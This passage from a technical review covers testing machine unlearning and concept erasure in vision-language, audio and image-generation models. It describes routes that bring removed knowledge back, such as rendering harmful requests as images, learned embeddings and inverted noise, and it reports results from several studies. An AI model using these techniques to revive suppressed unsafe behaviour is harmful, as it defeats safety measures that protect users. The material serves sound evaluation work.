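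The study has no reference model, so these percentages do not measure residual access. Even the strongest method left typed accuracy at 49.8%, so all the source routes were also still partly open. Heavier training might have extended the removal further to other routes, but also done more harm to performance on the retain set.

### When the model forgets only the face

Training a model on pictures to unlearn a fact might also change its answers to typed questions. To say where the person in a photograph was born, a model presumably identifies the person and then recalls the birthplace. A typed question about the birthplace needs the same stored fact, so training that suppresses it would affect both. But the training can also succeed by stopping the model from recognizing the person in the photograph, which would leave answers to typed questions unaffected.

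Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *PPU-Bench*, found strong signs of broken recognition. They used photographs to make models unlearn facts they already knew about 500 public figures. In one task, the model had to forget everything about a person, and in another, only the sensitive facts. The table gives the results for GradDiff. The forget-set scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

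| Model | What it had to forget | Photograph questions | Typed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Everything about the person | 0.707 → 0.149 | 0.748 → 0.760 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Sensitive facts only | 0.627 → 0.448 | 0.691 → 0.391 |
| Gemma3-12B | Everything about the person | 0.639 → 0.101 | 0.721 → 0.719 |
| Gemma3-12B | Sensitive facts only | 0.584 → 0.262 | 0.645 → 0.313 |

When the models had to forget everything about a person, their answers to typed questions hardly changed, although a test with photographs alone would have suggested that most of the knowledge was gone. When they had to forget only some facts about a person, they could no longer succeed by failing to recognise the face, because they still had to answer other questions about the same photograph. Their answers to typed questions then showed forgetting as well.

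This comparison covers one method, and the others gave less clear results. When the model had to forget everything, NPO on Qwen3-VL-8B lowered typed overlap from 0.748 to 0.613. But typed overlap for the retained people also fell, from 0.755 to 0.627, so general damage could account for nearly all of the drop. Guang and colleagues also tried new photographs of the same people. These brought back the most knowledge in the task of forgetting everything, which suggests that part of the suppression was specific to the training photographs.

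The results also depend on which weights are trained. *PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues, 2025) applied gradient ascent to LLaVA-1.5-13B, using picture and typed questions about the same people. When both the projection and the language model were trained, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 9.6% on picture questions and from 76.8% to 35.2% on typed ones. With the projection frozen, accuracy fell only to 24.8% on picture questions and to 33.2% on typed ones. Training the projection therefore added 15.2 points of apparent forgetting on picture questions and none on typed ones. Accuracy on the people the model was meant to retain also collapsed, to between 14.8% and 34.4%, so these runs are better evidence of where the damage occurred than of successful removal.

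As early as 2024, *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* reported that methods designed without regard to modality did not remove knowledge consistently across picture and text tests. A later benchmark, UMU-Bench, has 653 profiles and pairs picture and text questions to catch knowledge that disappears from only one of them, according to *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026). UMU-Bench extends MLLMU-Bench, and Kwon and colleagues found that the models they checked had barely learned MLLMU-Bench's facts. A tester who uses either benchmark should therefore first confirm that the model could answer both picture and text questions before the knowledge was removed.

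To help detect broken recognition, the tester asks the model to name the subject of each test picture before and after unlearning. If the model can no longer name the subject but still answers the typed question, unlearning has blocked access to the fact through the face without removing the fact. This check needs subjects that the original model is willing to name. If its developer has trained it not to identify people, the tester can use pictures of landmarks or book covers instead.

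### A study with the opposite result

Balaji and colleagues found that forgetting carried over better from text to pictures than from pictures to text. They trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to stop complying with dangerous requests, using gradient ascent on the harmful answers, refusal training on the same requests, and a penalty for changes in behaviour on harmless inputs.

For text unlearning, they used 1,500 typed requests and then tested the models on 500 pictures of written requests. For picture unlearning, they used 1,500 requests that came with images and then tested the models on 72 typed requests covering 12 of the same topics. They used LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, to identify unsafe replies, and they counted a reply as a non-refusal if it contained none of 28 common refusal phrases. The table gives the percentages of unsafe replies and non-refusals before and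 after unlearning.

| Model | Text to picture: unsafe | Text to picture: not refused | Picture to text: unsafe | Picture to text: not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.8 → 0.4 | 85.6 → 0.9 | 36.1 → 13.9 | 73.6 → 40.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 12.4 → 0.0 | 96.6 → 4.4 | 15.3 → 2.8 | 95.2 → 3.1 |
| IDEFICS | 0.3 → 0.0 | 92.6 → 0.0 | 31.9 → 9.7 | 100.0 → 31.9 |

Removing knowledge through text seems to remove it almost completely for pictures too in all three models. Removal through pictures carried over well to text in InstructBLIP but left a clear gap in the other two. Balaji and colleagues suggest that InstructBLIP's 32-vector bottleneck ties the two kinds of input closely together, while LLaVA's projection lets the language model process them more separately. This is plausible, but with only one model of each design, the effect of the design is hard to separate from other differences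 between the models.

Before any unlearning, IDEFICS gave unsafe replies to only 0.3% of the pictures, as measured by LlamaGuard, so the fall to zero afterward does not show that unlearning worked.

Balaji and colleagues also showed that forgetting can be limited to one input route. They repeated the picture unlearning while training only the encoder, only the connector or only the language model. When they trained only the connector of IDEFICS, the share of picture requests it did not refuse fell by 95%, but typed requests were unaffected. In all three models, unlearning affected typed requests only when the training changed the language model.

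### What could explain the conflict

The two studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | Liu and colleagues | Balaji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Facts about 250 subjects | Compliance with harmful requests |
| Picture used to test text unlearning | The subject | The written request |
| Main models | Qwen3-VL, 8B and 32B | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, 7B to 9B |
| Unlearning | Four methods, run separately | Gradient ascent combined with refusal training |
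| Sign of forgetting | Fewer correct answers | Fewer unsafe or unrefused replies |

The kind of picture probably explains much of the gap. A picture of a written request contains the same words as the typed version, so a model that reads them well may end up processing something close to the typed request, but a photograph of Taylor Swift does not contain her name. To check this explanation, a tester could take the UNLINK-VL models after text unlearning and show them the typed questions as pictures. If accuracy fell by about 41%, as it did for typed questions, the kind of picture would account for most of the gap. If it fell by about 14%, something else would have to explain the gap.

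The target probably matters as well. Harmful requests have something in common, so a model can learn from 1,500 examples a general tendency to refuse them, and that tendency can apply to new requests in new forms. Facts about 250 subjects have no common feature, so a model has to lose them one at a time or start refusing questions about everyone.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give some support for this in *Words Before Pixels*. They used NPO to suppress unsafe replies in LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested the model on VLGuard, a benchmark of safe and unsafe questions about images. Before unlearning, the model rejected or gave irrelevant replies to 28.7% of the unsafe questions. This rose to 35.3% after unlearning with 1,000 image-and-text examples, and to 58.8% when text descriptions replaced the images in the training examples. So for unsafe behaviour, training on text alone could work better on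 image questions than training on images and text did.

Text alone did not consistently do better than images, however. In a second set of runs, which also converted the retained examples to text, the figures were 46.0% with images and 46.3% with text. Mixing the two worked far better. With 500 image-and-text examples and 1,000 text ones, the model rejected or missed the point of 97.5% of unsafe questions, but it also did so for 35.1% of safe ones, up from 10.6%. Yao and colleagues limit their findings to targets that language can easily express, and say that identities and other visual targets may need more training with images.

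Refusal training alone does not seem to explain the conflict. In UNLINK-VL, full refusal training with text cut accuracy by 38% on typed questions but by only 12% on pictures. NPO had a similar effect.

Scoring explains some but not all of the difference. Balaji and colleagues had three people label a sample of replies, and LlamaGuard had missed 49% of those the labellers judged unsafe. It had missed 74% of the unsafe replies from unlearned models, so the unsafe rates after unlearning could be several times too low. But even four times LLaVA's 0.4% would be under 2%, and the refusal count gives a similarly low figure, so the good result on those 500 pictures seems real.

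The result for the reverse direction is less certain because that test used a different and much smaller set of questions. Some of the 72 typed requests were academic or fictional, and a model can answer such questions harmlessly without refusing. LLaVA also often repeated the question, or said it did not know in words the refusal search did not detect. These responses inflate the "not refused" figures for typed questions and make the difference between the two directions look larger. UNLINK-VL used the same facts in both directions, so the asymmetry it found is better evidence.

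The studies are therefore compatible. The UNLINK-VL result is much more relevant to claims that a model has lost facts about a person, and text unlearning should not be assumed to work on photographs until someone tests it on them. The results of Balaji and colleagues apply to claims that a model will refuse a type of request.

### Showing the question as a picture of text

Even for refusals, the good result on pictures of written requests did not hold for new pictures of such requests. Balaji and colleagues made 90 with more varied wording and layout, and gave them to the models that had unlearned from text. The figures below are for ordinary unlearning, without CrossInf, the repair method they propose.

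| Model after text unlearning | Unsafe on the 500 earlier pictures | Unsafe on the new pictures | Not refused on the new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.4% | 16.3% | 69.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.0% | 19.2% | 57.7% |
| IDEFICS | 0.0% | 39.4% | 64.4% |

The unsafe replies show that the models could still produce some of the content they were supposed to withhold, but the evidence does not establish Balaji and colleagues' conclusion that most of the removed behaviour came back. They give no scores for the original models on the new pictures, so readers cannot calculate how much of the original access remained, and a reply that does not refuse may still be useless. For IDEFICS, the new pictures opened a route that the earlier set had not, which is a good reason to test more than one style of picture.

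A tester can check the image route harmlessly with biographical facts, such as a person's birthplace. The tester puts each typed question into an image as plain text and asks the model to answer it, then repeats this with a different font, text size and layout. As controls, the tester also needs to have the model copy out the question, to show that it can read the image, and answer questions in images about the retain set (the facts it was meant to keep), to show that it will answer questions in this form. If the model answers "I don't know" to a typed question but gives the birthplace when the same words appear in an image, the unlearning depended on how the words entered the model.

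### Whether the model learned the fact from text or pictures

The form in which a model first learned a fact may affect how well forgetting it in one form carries over to another. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma-3-4B to name 100 invented people. They trained one version on computer-generated photographs and another on written descriptions of the people's appearance, then tested the models with a new photograph and a new description of each person.

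Learning itself carried over unevenly between descriptions and photographs. In one set of runs, models that had learned about people from descriptions could name all of them from a new description but only about 35% from a photograph. Models that had learned from photographs could name everyone from a new photograph and 62% to 68% from a description. Larger models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, were more accurate on both, but the share that carried over hardly changed.

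Wen and colleagues then tried to remove the names. Gradient ascent was hard to tune and damaged the models, so they continued the training with a wrong name for each person and measured how often the model still gave the original one. They did this with photographs and with descriptions, for both versions of the model:

- When they used the form from which the model had learned, accuracy fell by a similar proportion on photographs and descriptions.
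- When they used the other form, accuracy fell mainly on that form. For example, a model that had learned from photographs and unlearned from descriptions could still recognise most of the photographs.

If this holds more widely, a developer who knows how the material entered the training data should unlearn it in that form first. The result is hard to apply to UNLINK-VL, though. Models probably learned most facts about famous people from text, so text unlearning should have carried over well to pictures, and it did not. An important difference is that Wen and colleagues removed the link between a person's appearance and their name, while the task in UNLINK-VL was to remove a fact about someone the model could already recognise. Wen and colleagues' study also covers only one small model, 100 people and an unusual unlearning method.

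In another experiment, Wen and colleagues taught models to name a person and, separately, to give a favourite number for each name. The models learned both almost perfectly. When asked for the number directly, a model that had learned names from photographs was right for 65% of the photographs, while a model that had learned names from descriptions was right only 11% of the time when given a description. So a model may be able to identify a subject and state a fact about it, yet fail to combine the two. To check that a picture route was open, the tester has to ask the original model the full picture question, because success on the two parts is not enough.

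### Spoken questions

Evidence on speech is limited, and searches found no published test that removes facts using typed text and then asks for them aloud, or the reverse. A survey, *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026), notes that earlier surveys concentrated on text or images. Most work on speech removes something other than facts. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) aims to remove traces of particular speakers from systems that transcribe speech, and says that only a few studies have tried unlearning in such systems. *QR-Erase* (2026) removes chosen recordings or whole classes of them.

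The closest study is *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (Liu, 2026). Liu, who is not the Liu on the UNLINK-VL team, taught Qwen2.5-Omni-7B invented facts about roughly 800 people, using spoken questions with typed answers. The forget set had 1,000 questions about private details such as phone numbers and salaries, and the retain set had 1,000 about hobbies and tastes. Speech software read out the questions, with one group of voices for training and another for testing. The study also includes a reference model, so readers can calculate residual access.

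| Model | Private details given | Residual access | Retained details given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 1.00 | 65.3% |
| Reference | 0.7% | 0.00 | 70.4% |
| Gradient ascent, 15 passes | 9.7% | 0.18 | 62.1% |
| Gradient ascent, 20 passes | 2.4% | 0.03 | 53.2% |
| Direct preference optimisation, 30 passes | 8.6% | 0.16 | 53.7% |
| Refusal training, 5 passes | 7.9% | 0.15 | 43.7% |

With gradient ascent, most of the forgetting carried over to unfamiliar voices before the model lost much else. Closing the last part of the gap took five more passes, which lowered accuracy on harmless facts about the same people by about nine points. At a similar level of forgetting, refusal training did the most damage to the details the model was meant to keep.

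The test changed only the voice and kept the wording of each question the same as in training, so the results do not cover spoken paraphrases. They also do not show whether typing the question into the model, which accepts text, would bring back a private detail. The original model gave only about half of the private details, so the test provides little evidence about the rest.

The value of a separate speech test depends on how the system handles sound. Some systems transcribe the recording and pass the text to a language model, so a tester can cover much of this route by typing questions with likely transcription errors, such as misspelt names. Other models, such as the one in Liu's study, convert sound into vectors and feed these to the language model without a transcript. For these models, speech is a separate input route, just as images are.

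To test speech input, a tester can have speech software read the matched typed questions aloud in several voices, and add some human recordings because synthetic speech is unusually clear. The original, reference and unlearned models should each answer the typed and spoken versions. Names are the main new source of error, because invented and foreign names are easy to mishear, and a model that mishears "Kalkidan Abera" will seem to have forgotten her. To tell mishearing from forgetting, the tester can ask the model to write down the question it heard. The tester should set aside any question for which the original model gets the name wrong.

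## Testing image generators with reference images, learned embeddings and chosen noise

Besides a typed prompt, an image generator can take a learned embedding or start from noise the tester chose. Testers make both from pictures of the removed concept, so if the concept reappears, it may have come from the input rather than the model.

### How noise and a prompt become a picture

Most published tests use Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open text-to-image model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes its three parts. An autoencoder compresses pictures into smaller arrays of numbers, called *latents*, and turns latents back into pictures. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings. A denoising network sits between them and has learned from captioned pictures to predict the random noise added to a latent.

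The model makes a picture as follows:

1. The text encoder converts the prompt into embeddings.
2. The sampler, the program that runs the process, draws a latent of pure random noise. In Stable Diffusion v1.4 this is 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers.
3. The denoising network predicts the noise in the latent. Its *cross-attention* layers read the text embeddings, so the prediction depends on the prompt.
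4. The sampler removes some of the predicted noise and returns to step 3, typically 50 times in all.
5. The autoencoder turns the finished latent into a picture.

In step 3 the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = empty + α · (prompted − empty)

A typical α is 7.5. If the user's prompt is empty, the difference is zero and only the empty-prompt prediction remains, so an erasure tied to the concept's name has little to act on.

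### What ESD, UCE and Receler change

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) trains the denoising network further so that its noise prediction for an erased concept, such as "Van Gogh", steers the image away from that concept.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new values for the cross-attention matrices that process the text embeddings, without any training. If c₁ is the embedding of "Van Gogh", c₂ the embedding of a substitute such as "artist" and W₀ an original matrix, UCE finds a new matrix W that brings W·c₁ as close as possible to W₀·c₂. Extra terms in the calculation help preserve other concepts. The network then responds to "Van Gogh" much as it used to respond to "artist".

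Receler adds small trainable modules to the network and trains them against prompts written to bring the removed concept back. This should make the removal harder to bypass with unusual wording, but the training still relies on text prompts.

### Three routes into an image generator

The ordinary route is a *text prompt* that names the concept.

The second route is an embedding learned by *textual inversion*. The tester freezes the model, adds noise to a reference picture, and has the network predict that noise, given a prompt containing a made-up word. The tester repeatedly adjusts the word's embedding to reduce the prediction error until prompts with that word produce the thing in the picture. People use this method to get pictures of particular objects that no ordinary word describes.

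The third route is starting noise recovered from a picture by *DDIM inversion*. DDIM is a sampler that can run without adding randomness, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. Inversion runs its steps backwards, from a finished picture to the noise that would produce it. Each backward step needs the network's prediction for a latent the tester has not yet found, so the standard method uses the prediction for the previous latent instead, which introduces small errors that add up. Image-editing software uses inversion to alter existing pictures.

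Some generators also accept a reference picture directly as an image prompt. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) lists one earlier test with image prompts, RECALL, and work in which further training on unrelated data brought back an erased concept.

### M-ErasureBench

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared the three routes on ten everyday concepts, including airplanes, cats and trucks. They erased each concept from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler. They generated 150 pictures per concept, using five short prompts with 30 random seeds each, and the unaltered model's pictures served as references for the other two routes. They used GroundingDINO, an object detector, to check whether the concept appeared in each new picture.

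A tester who has the erased model's weights can use that model to learn the embedding or recover the noise. A tester without them can use the original model instead, then give the result to the erased model as input. The table shows the percentage of pictures that contained the concept.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
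| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| The same, with slightly noisy reference pictures | 74.0 | 54.2 | 15.1 |
| Noise from the erased model, no prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Noise from the original model, no prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Noise from the erased model, concept named | 57.5 | 91.2 | 59.7 |
| Noise from the original model, concept named | 39.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 |

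The original model drew the concept for 96.1% of text prompts. After erasure, even plain text prompts sometimes still produced the concept, especially for automobiles, which appeared in 59.3% of ESD's pictures.

Embeddings learned without the erased model's weights were much less effective, and Receler blocked them about as well as it blocked text. Adding a little noise to the reference pictures substantially raised the rates for ESD and UCE, which Weng and colleagues attribute to a shift in the embedding's meaning. The rates also varied widely between concepts. With embeddings learned on the erased model, Receler let dogs through 92% of the time and birds 18%.

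Recovered noise worked best with no prompt, as expected from the guidance formula. With UCE, the rate was almost the same whether the noise came from the erased model or the original. UCE changes only how the network processes text, so with an empty prompt the edited network may behave almost exactly like the original. ESD's lower rate of 57.3% suggests that its training also changed how the network behaves without a prompt.

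The tester does not need the exact original model to recover the noise. When Weng and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.5, a close relative of the original, the no-prompt rates were 89.9% for ESD, 78.1% for UCE and 90.5% for Receler. A tester without the weights still needs a service that accepts embeddings or starting noise, so a website with only a text box is not enough.

Weng and colleagues conclude that the erasure methods mostly disrupt the link between text and image and leave the concept in the model. This conclusion depends on the concept having come from the model, which their benchmark can't check because it has no control model. They also propose a repair, IRECE.

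### Whether the concept came from the model or the input

For each route, there is reason to doubt that producing an erased concept shows the model still knows it. Textual inversion is designed to make a model draw things it has no word for, so a successful embedding may have combined shapes and textures that the model would know anyway. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) reports that embeddings able to recall an erased concept exist near any random prompt embedding, so learned embeddings are a very permissive input.

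For recovered noise, the problem follows from the algebra. With no prompt, one DDIM step turns the noisier latent z(t) into a cleaner one:

z(t−1) = A · z(t) + B · ε(z(t))

Here ε is the network's noise prediction, and A and B are fixed numbers for each step. Inversion starts with z(t−1) and looks for a z(t) that satisfies the equation. If it finds one, the sampler will by definition turn that z(t) back into z(t−1). Solving the equation exactly at all 50 steps would therefore reproduce the original picture with any network for which solutions exist, even one that had learned nothing.

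Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *TINA+* that this happens in practice. They replaced the denoising network with an untrained network with random weights. They applied standard DDIM inversion with an empty prompt to 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of Taylor Swift, and generated pictures from the recovered noise. Classifiers recognised Van Gogh's style in 48% of the results and Taylor Swift in 86%.

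M-ErasureBench used the same kind of inversion to get 92.9% for ESD, so that figure is weak evidence that ESD left the concept in the model. The size of the overestimate is unknown. Subtracting 86 from 92.9 would not give it, because the two studies used different concepts and detectors.

The figures for noise from the original model are somewhat stronger evidence, because the equation then holds for the original network and not for the erased one, so nothing guarantees that the picture will return. UCE is an exception if its network behaves like the original when the prompt is empty. For all three methods, the noise may also keep a rough outline of the picture, which the erased model would only have to fill in.

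### How TINA+ constrains the noise

More accurate inversion produces more false recoveries. An earlier version of the method, TINA, solved the equation at each step by optimisation, and the random network's rates rose to 60% for Van Gogh and 88% for Taylor Swift. TINA+ adds two restrictions.

The first concerns the start of the inversion, where the latent contains very little noise and the calculation is unstable. TINA+ skips the first tenth of the steps by mixing the picture's latent with fresh random noise, in the proportions training would use at that point, and continues from there. With this change alone, the random network's rates were 28% and 60%.

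The second restriction limits how far the *energy* of the latent, the sum of its squared values, can fall. As ordinary noise replaces a picture, the expected energy at step t is

m(t) = a(t) · E₀ + (1 − a(t)) · D

where E₀ is the energy of the clean latent, D is the number of values in it, and a(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as noise takes over. Clean latents have less energy than pure noise, so the energy should rise towards D. On the random network it fell instead. Inversion had found a path back to the picture that no normal noising process would take.

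TINA+ penalises a latent whose energy is more than 10 standard deviations below the expected value. Near the end of the inversion, the expected energy is about 16,384 and the standard deviation is √(2 × 16,384), or about 181, so the penalty starts below about 14,570. With both restrictions, the classifiers did not recognise Van Gogh's style or Taylor Swift in any picture from the random network.

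This removes the crudest false positives, but two gaps remain. Energy measures only the overall size of the numbers. Shuffling all 16,384 numbers would leave the energy unchanged, so noise with a normal energy could still contain an outline of the picture. A random network is also a weak control, because it cannot draw anything. A trained model that had never seen a church could still draw walls, windows and sky, and might rebuild a picture of a church from suitable noise. Xiang and colleagues did not test such a model.

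### Recovery across twelve erasure methods

Xiang and colleagues tested TINA+ on models from which concepts had been erased, using twelve erasure methods in total and up to eight per concept. The target pictures came from the unaltered Stable Diffusion v1.4. For comparison, the table also includes UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for text prompts that bring the concept back and was the strongest text attack on average. The figures show the percentage of attempts that a classifier counted as successful.

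| Erased concept | UnlearnDiffAtk, average | TINA+, average | TINA+, range across methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 57.5 | 91.7 | 73.7–100 |
| Van Gogh's style | 46.9 | 66.8 | 46–74 |
| Church | 49.8 | 89.5 | 78–94 |
| Garbage truck | 39.3 | 79.3 | 66–90 |
| Parachute | 56.8 | 88.5 | 80–94 |
| Tench (a fish) | 32.3 | 75.0 | 64–82 |

The gap was widest for methods that train against hostile prompts. After erasure with STEREO, one of these methods, none of the five text attacks produced a recognisable picture of Taylor Swift, Elon Musk or the singer Adam Lambert, but TINA+ succeeded in 94%, 46% and 64% of attempts respectively. TINA+ also worked on PixArt, a model with a different kind of denoising network. After ESD erased parachutes from PixArt, ordinary prompts never produced one, but TINA+ succeeded for 42 of 50 pictures.

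Xiang and colleagues take this as evidence that erasure hides visual knowledge without removing it. Another possible explanation is that TINA+ mostly measures how well a model can rebuild a picture that the tester has supplied. For churches, seven of the eight methods gave TINA+ rates between 90% and 94%, although prompt search gave rates from 4% to 98% on the same seven. Under either explanation, the TINA+ rates should be similar across methods.

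In an earlier study, *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) inverted pictures of six erased concepts into noise, using models altered by nine erasure methods. They did the same with everyday photographs that did not contain the erased concept. They measured how far the likelihood of each set of recovered noise was from that of true random noise, then divided the distance for the erased concept by the distance for the photographs. Successful erasure should make this ratio large. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD, and many altered models had ratios similar to the original model's.

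So erasure did little to make the noise behind these pictures less plausible. But under the standard normal distribution, a latent's likelihood depends only on its energy, so this measure, like the constraint in TINA+, misses any other differences between latents. The photographs also showed things the model had learned, so the results don't show how an unknown object would have scored. Rusanovsky and colleagues define memory to include whatever a model can generate by generalising from its training. By that definition, a model that had never seen a church but could rebuild one would count as remembering churches. The definition suits claims about what a model can output, but it is too broad for claims that knowledge has gone.

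### Tests that supply less of the picture

A test is more informative when its input contains less about the concept. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) ran several tests, whose inputs contain different amounts of information about the concept, on ten objects and three art styles. They distinguish two ways erasure could work. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the model steers away from a concept it could still draw. In *destruction-based removal*, the model becomes unlikely to generate the concept, whatever the guidance.

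The table orders some of their tests roughly by how much the tester supplies. It gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier detected the concept. ESD-x is the version of ESD that trains only the cross-attention layers.

| Input | ESD-x | UCE | Task vector | Gradient ascent | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 3.6 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Text prompt, extra random noise at every step | 30.7 | 21.9 | 11.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
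| Learned embedding | 65.9 | 71.2 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Picture begun by the original model, 5 of 50 steps | 37.8 | 42.7 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Picture begun by the original model, 10 of 50 steps | 54.8 | 62.1 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 |
| *Unrelated concepts, text prompt* | *71.3* | *75.0* | *60.4* | *52.2* | *52.8* |

The row with extra random noise is the best evidence here that some models still contain the concept. The noise has no information about the concept, so apart from the name in the prompt, everything in the picture must come from the model. With this noise, ESD-x and UCE produced the concept in 30.7% and 21.9% of cases, compared with about 4% with an ordinary prompt.

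These rates are somewhat inflated, because Lu and colleagues ran the test several times and kept the picture closest to the concept. Much of the increase also occurs without any special technique. Samplers with a normal amount of randomness gave about 20% for ESD-x and 17% to 18% for UCE, while a deterministic sampler gave close to 0%. A tester who uses only the deterministic sampler could therefore miss a leak that ordinary users would find.

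Gradient ascent and STEREO resisted nearly every attempt to recover the removed concept, which shows that a learned embedding cannot make every model generate a concept. But both methods left accuracy on unrelated concepts at only 52% to 53%, so general damage to the model may explain some of this resistance.

STEREO also has the most conflicting evidence. Lu and colleagues recovered its erased concepts only 6.3% of the time with a learned embedding, while TINA+ succeeded in 66% to 80% of attempts on objects. The type of input explains at least part of this gap, since Xiang and colleagues found the same gap within their own study. After STEREO erased tench, learned embeddings succeeded in 2% of attempts, while recovered noise succeeded in 66%. Either STEREO blocked the text pathway and left the visual knowledge intact, or the 16,384 chosen numbers in the noise supplied what the model lacked.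 A control model that can generate images but never learned the concept would help distinguish these explanations.

Lu and colleagues masked part of a picture of the concept and had the erased models fill in the gap. The classifier found the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the results, compared with 77.7% for the unaltered model. This isn't good evidence of almost complete recovery, because the classifier also saw the parts of the picture that the tester had supplied. A score limited to the filled area was 22.7 to 26.9 for the erased models, compared with 29.5 for the unaltered model.

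### Changing the model's internal activity

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, avoided supplying a picture altogether. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. Their test has four main steps:

1. Run the original and erased models on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "cat" and "dog" in the same scene.
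2. Find features that respond to the concept in the original model but respond more weakly after erasure.
3. Take the original model's average response on 30 of these features and add it to the erased model's activity while it draws new scenes.
4. Repeat with the same values on randomly chosen features.

Adding values to a model's internal activity requires the ability to change that activity, so it is not an input route. It tests whether someone with that access can still recover the concept. Because the added values are the same for every prompt and seed, they cannot encode a particular picture.

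The study covers six erasure methods and 13 concepts. In 67 of the 78 combinations, the original model drew the concept and the erased model suppressed it often enough to run the test. Shi and colleagues counted a combination as recovered if the chosen features beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test confirmed the difference. They used two rules for choosing where in the network to intervene. One gave 22 recoveries, the other gave 37, and 40 combinations were recovered under at least one rule.

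| Type of concept | Combinations tested | Recovered under either rule |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 28 | 26 |
| Art styles | 19 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 9 |

The total of 40 is generous because it takes the better of two attempts on the same test scenes, some of which the researchers had already inspected. When they fixed the procedure in advance and tried new scenes for cats erased with UCE, the concept appeared in 7 of 48 pictures and in none for random features, a difference below their own 20-point threshold. Detectors also accepted some poor pictures, such as ones that showed cat fur but no cat. In a separate sample of the cat pictures, human raters found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20, compared with 1 of 20 for random features.

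Random features of similar size rarely produced the concept, which addresses part of the concern about supplied information. Features for a different concept did little better. But the added values come from the original model, and they could produce the concept even when the prompt did not mention it. Shi and colleagues therefore say that the erased model may have built the concept from these values, and they leave open how much it had retained.

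The low rates for styles and characters don't show that erasure removed those concepts. Adding the average difference in activity between the two kinds of prompt, without using a sparse autoencoder, brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner in cases where the chosen autoencoder features had mostly failed.

### Adding a control object

A tester who cannot retrain the generator without the concept can use a cheaper control: an object that the model has never seen, such as a newly designed toy, put through the same procedure on the same model. This plays the same part as the never-learned facts that Yang and Yeung used for language models:

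1. Collect about 50 pictures of the erased concept and 50 of the new object, with a similar amount of detail. Confirm that a written description of the new object does not make the original model draw it.
2. Learn embeddings and recover starting noise for both sets, on the original model and on the erased one.
3. Generate pictures from each, and have people who do not know which model produced them judge whether the concept or object is recognisable.
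4. With the learned embeddings, also ask for scenes that appear in none of the reference pictures, such as the object on a beach.

The tester can then use the new object's score on the erased model as the reference score in the formula for residual access. Suppose recovered noise brings back the erased concept in 95% of attempts on the original model and 90% on the erased one. If the new object comes back 5% of the time, residual access is (0.90 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.94, and most of the recovery depends on the model's knowledge of the concept. If the new object comes back 85% of the time, residual access is (0.90 − 0.85) / (0.95 − 0.85) = 0.50, but the scores are so close together that the tester should treat the route as uninformative. The comparison assumes that the two sets of pictures are equally easy to rebuild, which the tester can check roughly by using several new objects.

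Step 4 matters because recovered noise usually reproduces the picture the tester started with, and someone who already has that picture gains little from getting it back. An embedding that places an erased person or character in new scenes gives its user something new, so it is more important for a claim about misuse.

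## Testing for routes nobody listed: prompt search, repeated sampling and retraining

A tester can list only the routes that someone has thought of. Few would have listed putting Hindi text before an English question, which brought back removed knowledge in one of the models that Jang and colleagues tested. Testers can also look for leftover knowledge without naming a route in advance, by asking the same question many times, letting a program search for prompts, training the model a little further or compressing its weights. Several of these tests give the model something it did not have before, such as a hint or new training, so a removed fact that reappears may have come from the test.

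### Asking the same question many times

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Benchmarks mostly use *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable token and so gives the same answer every time. Chat products often pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so an answer that never appears under greedy decoding can still appear occasionally. Anyone who can send queries to the model can test for this.

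If p is the chance that one answer leaks a fact, the chance of at least one leak in k independent answers is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A fact that leaks in 2% of answers therefore has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 50 answers, and a 95% chance in 149.

This calculation applies to a single fact, not to an average leak rate across many facts. If the average were 2% because one fact in fifty leaked every time and the others never did, sampling fifty answers per question would still disclose only 2% of the facts.

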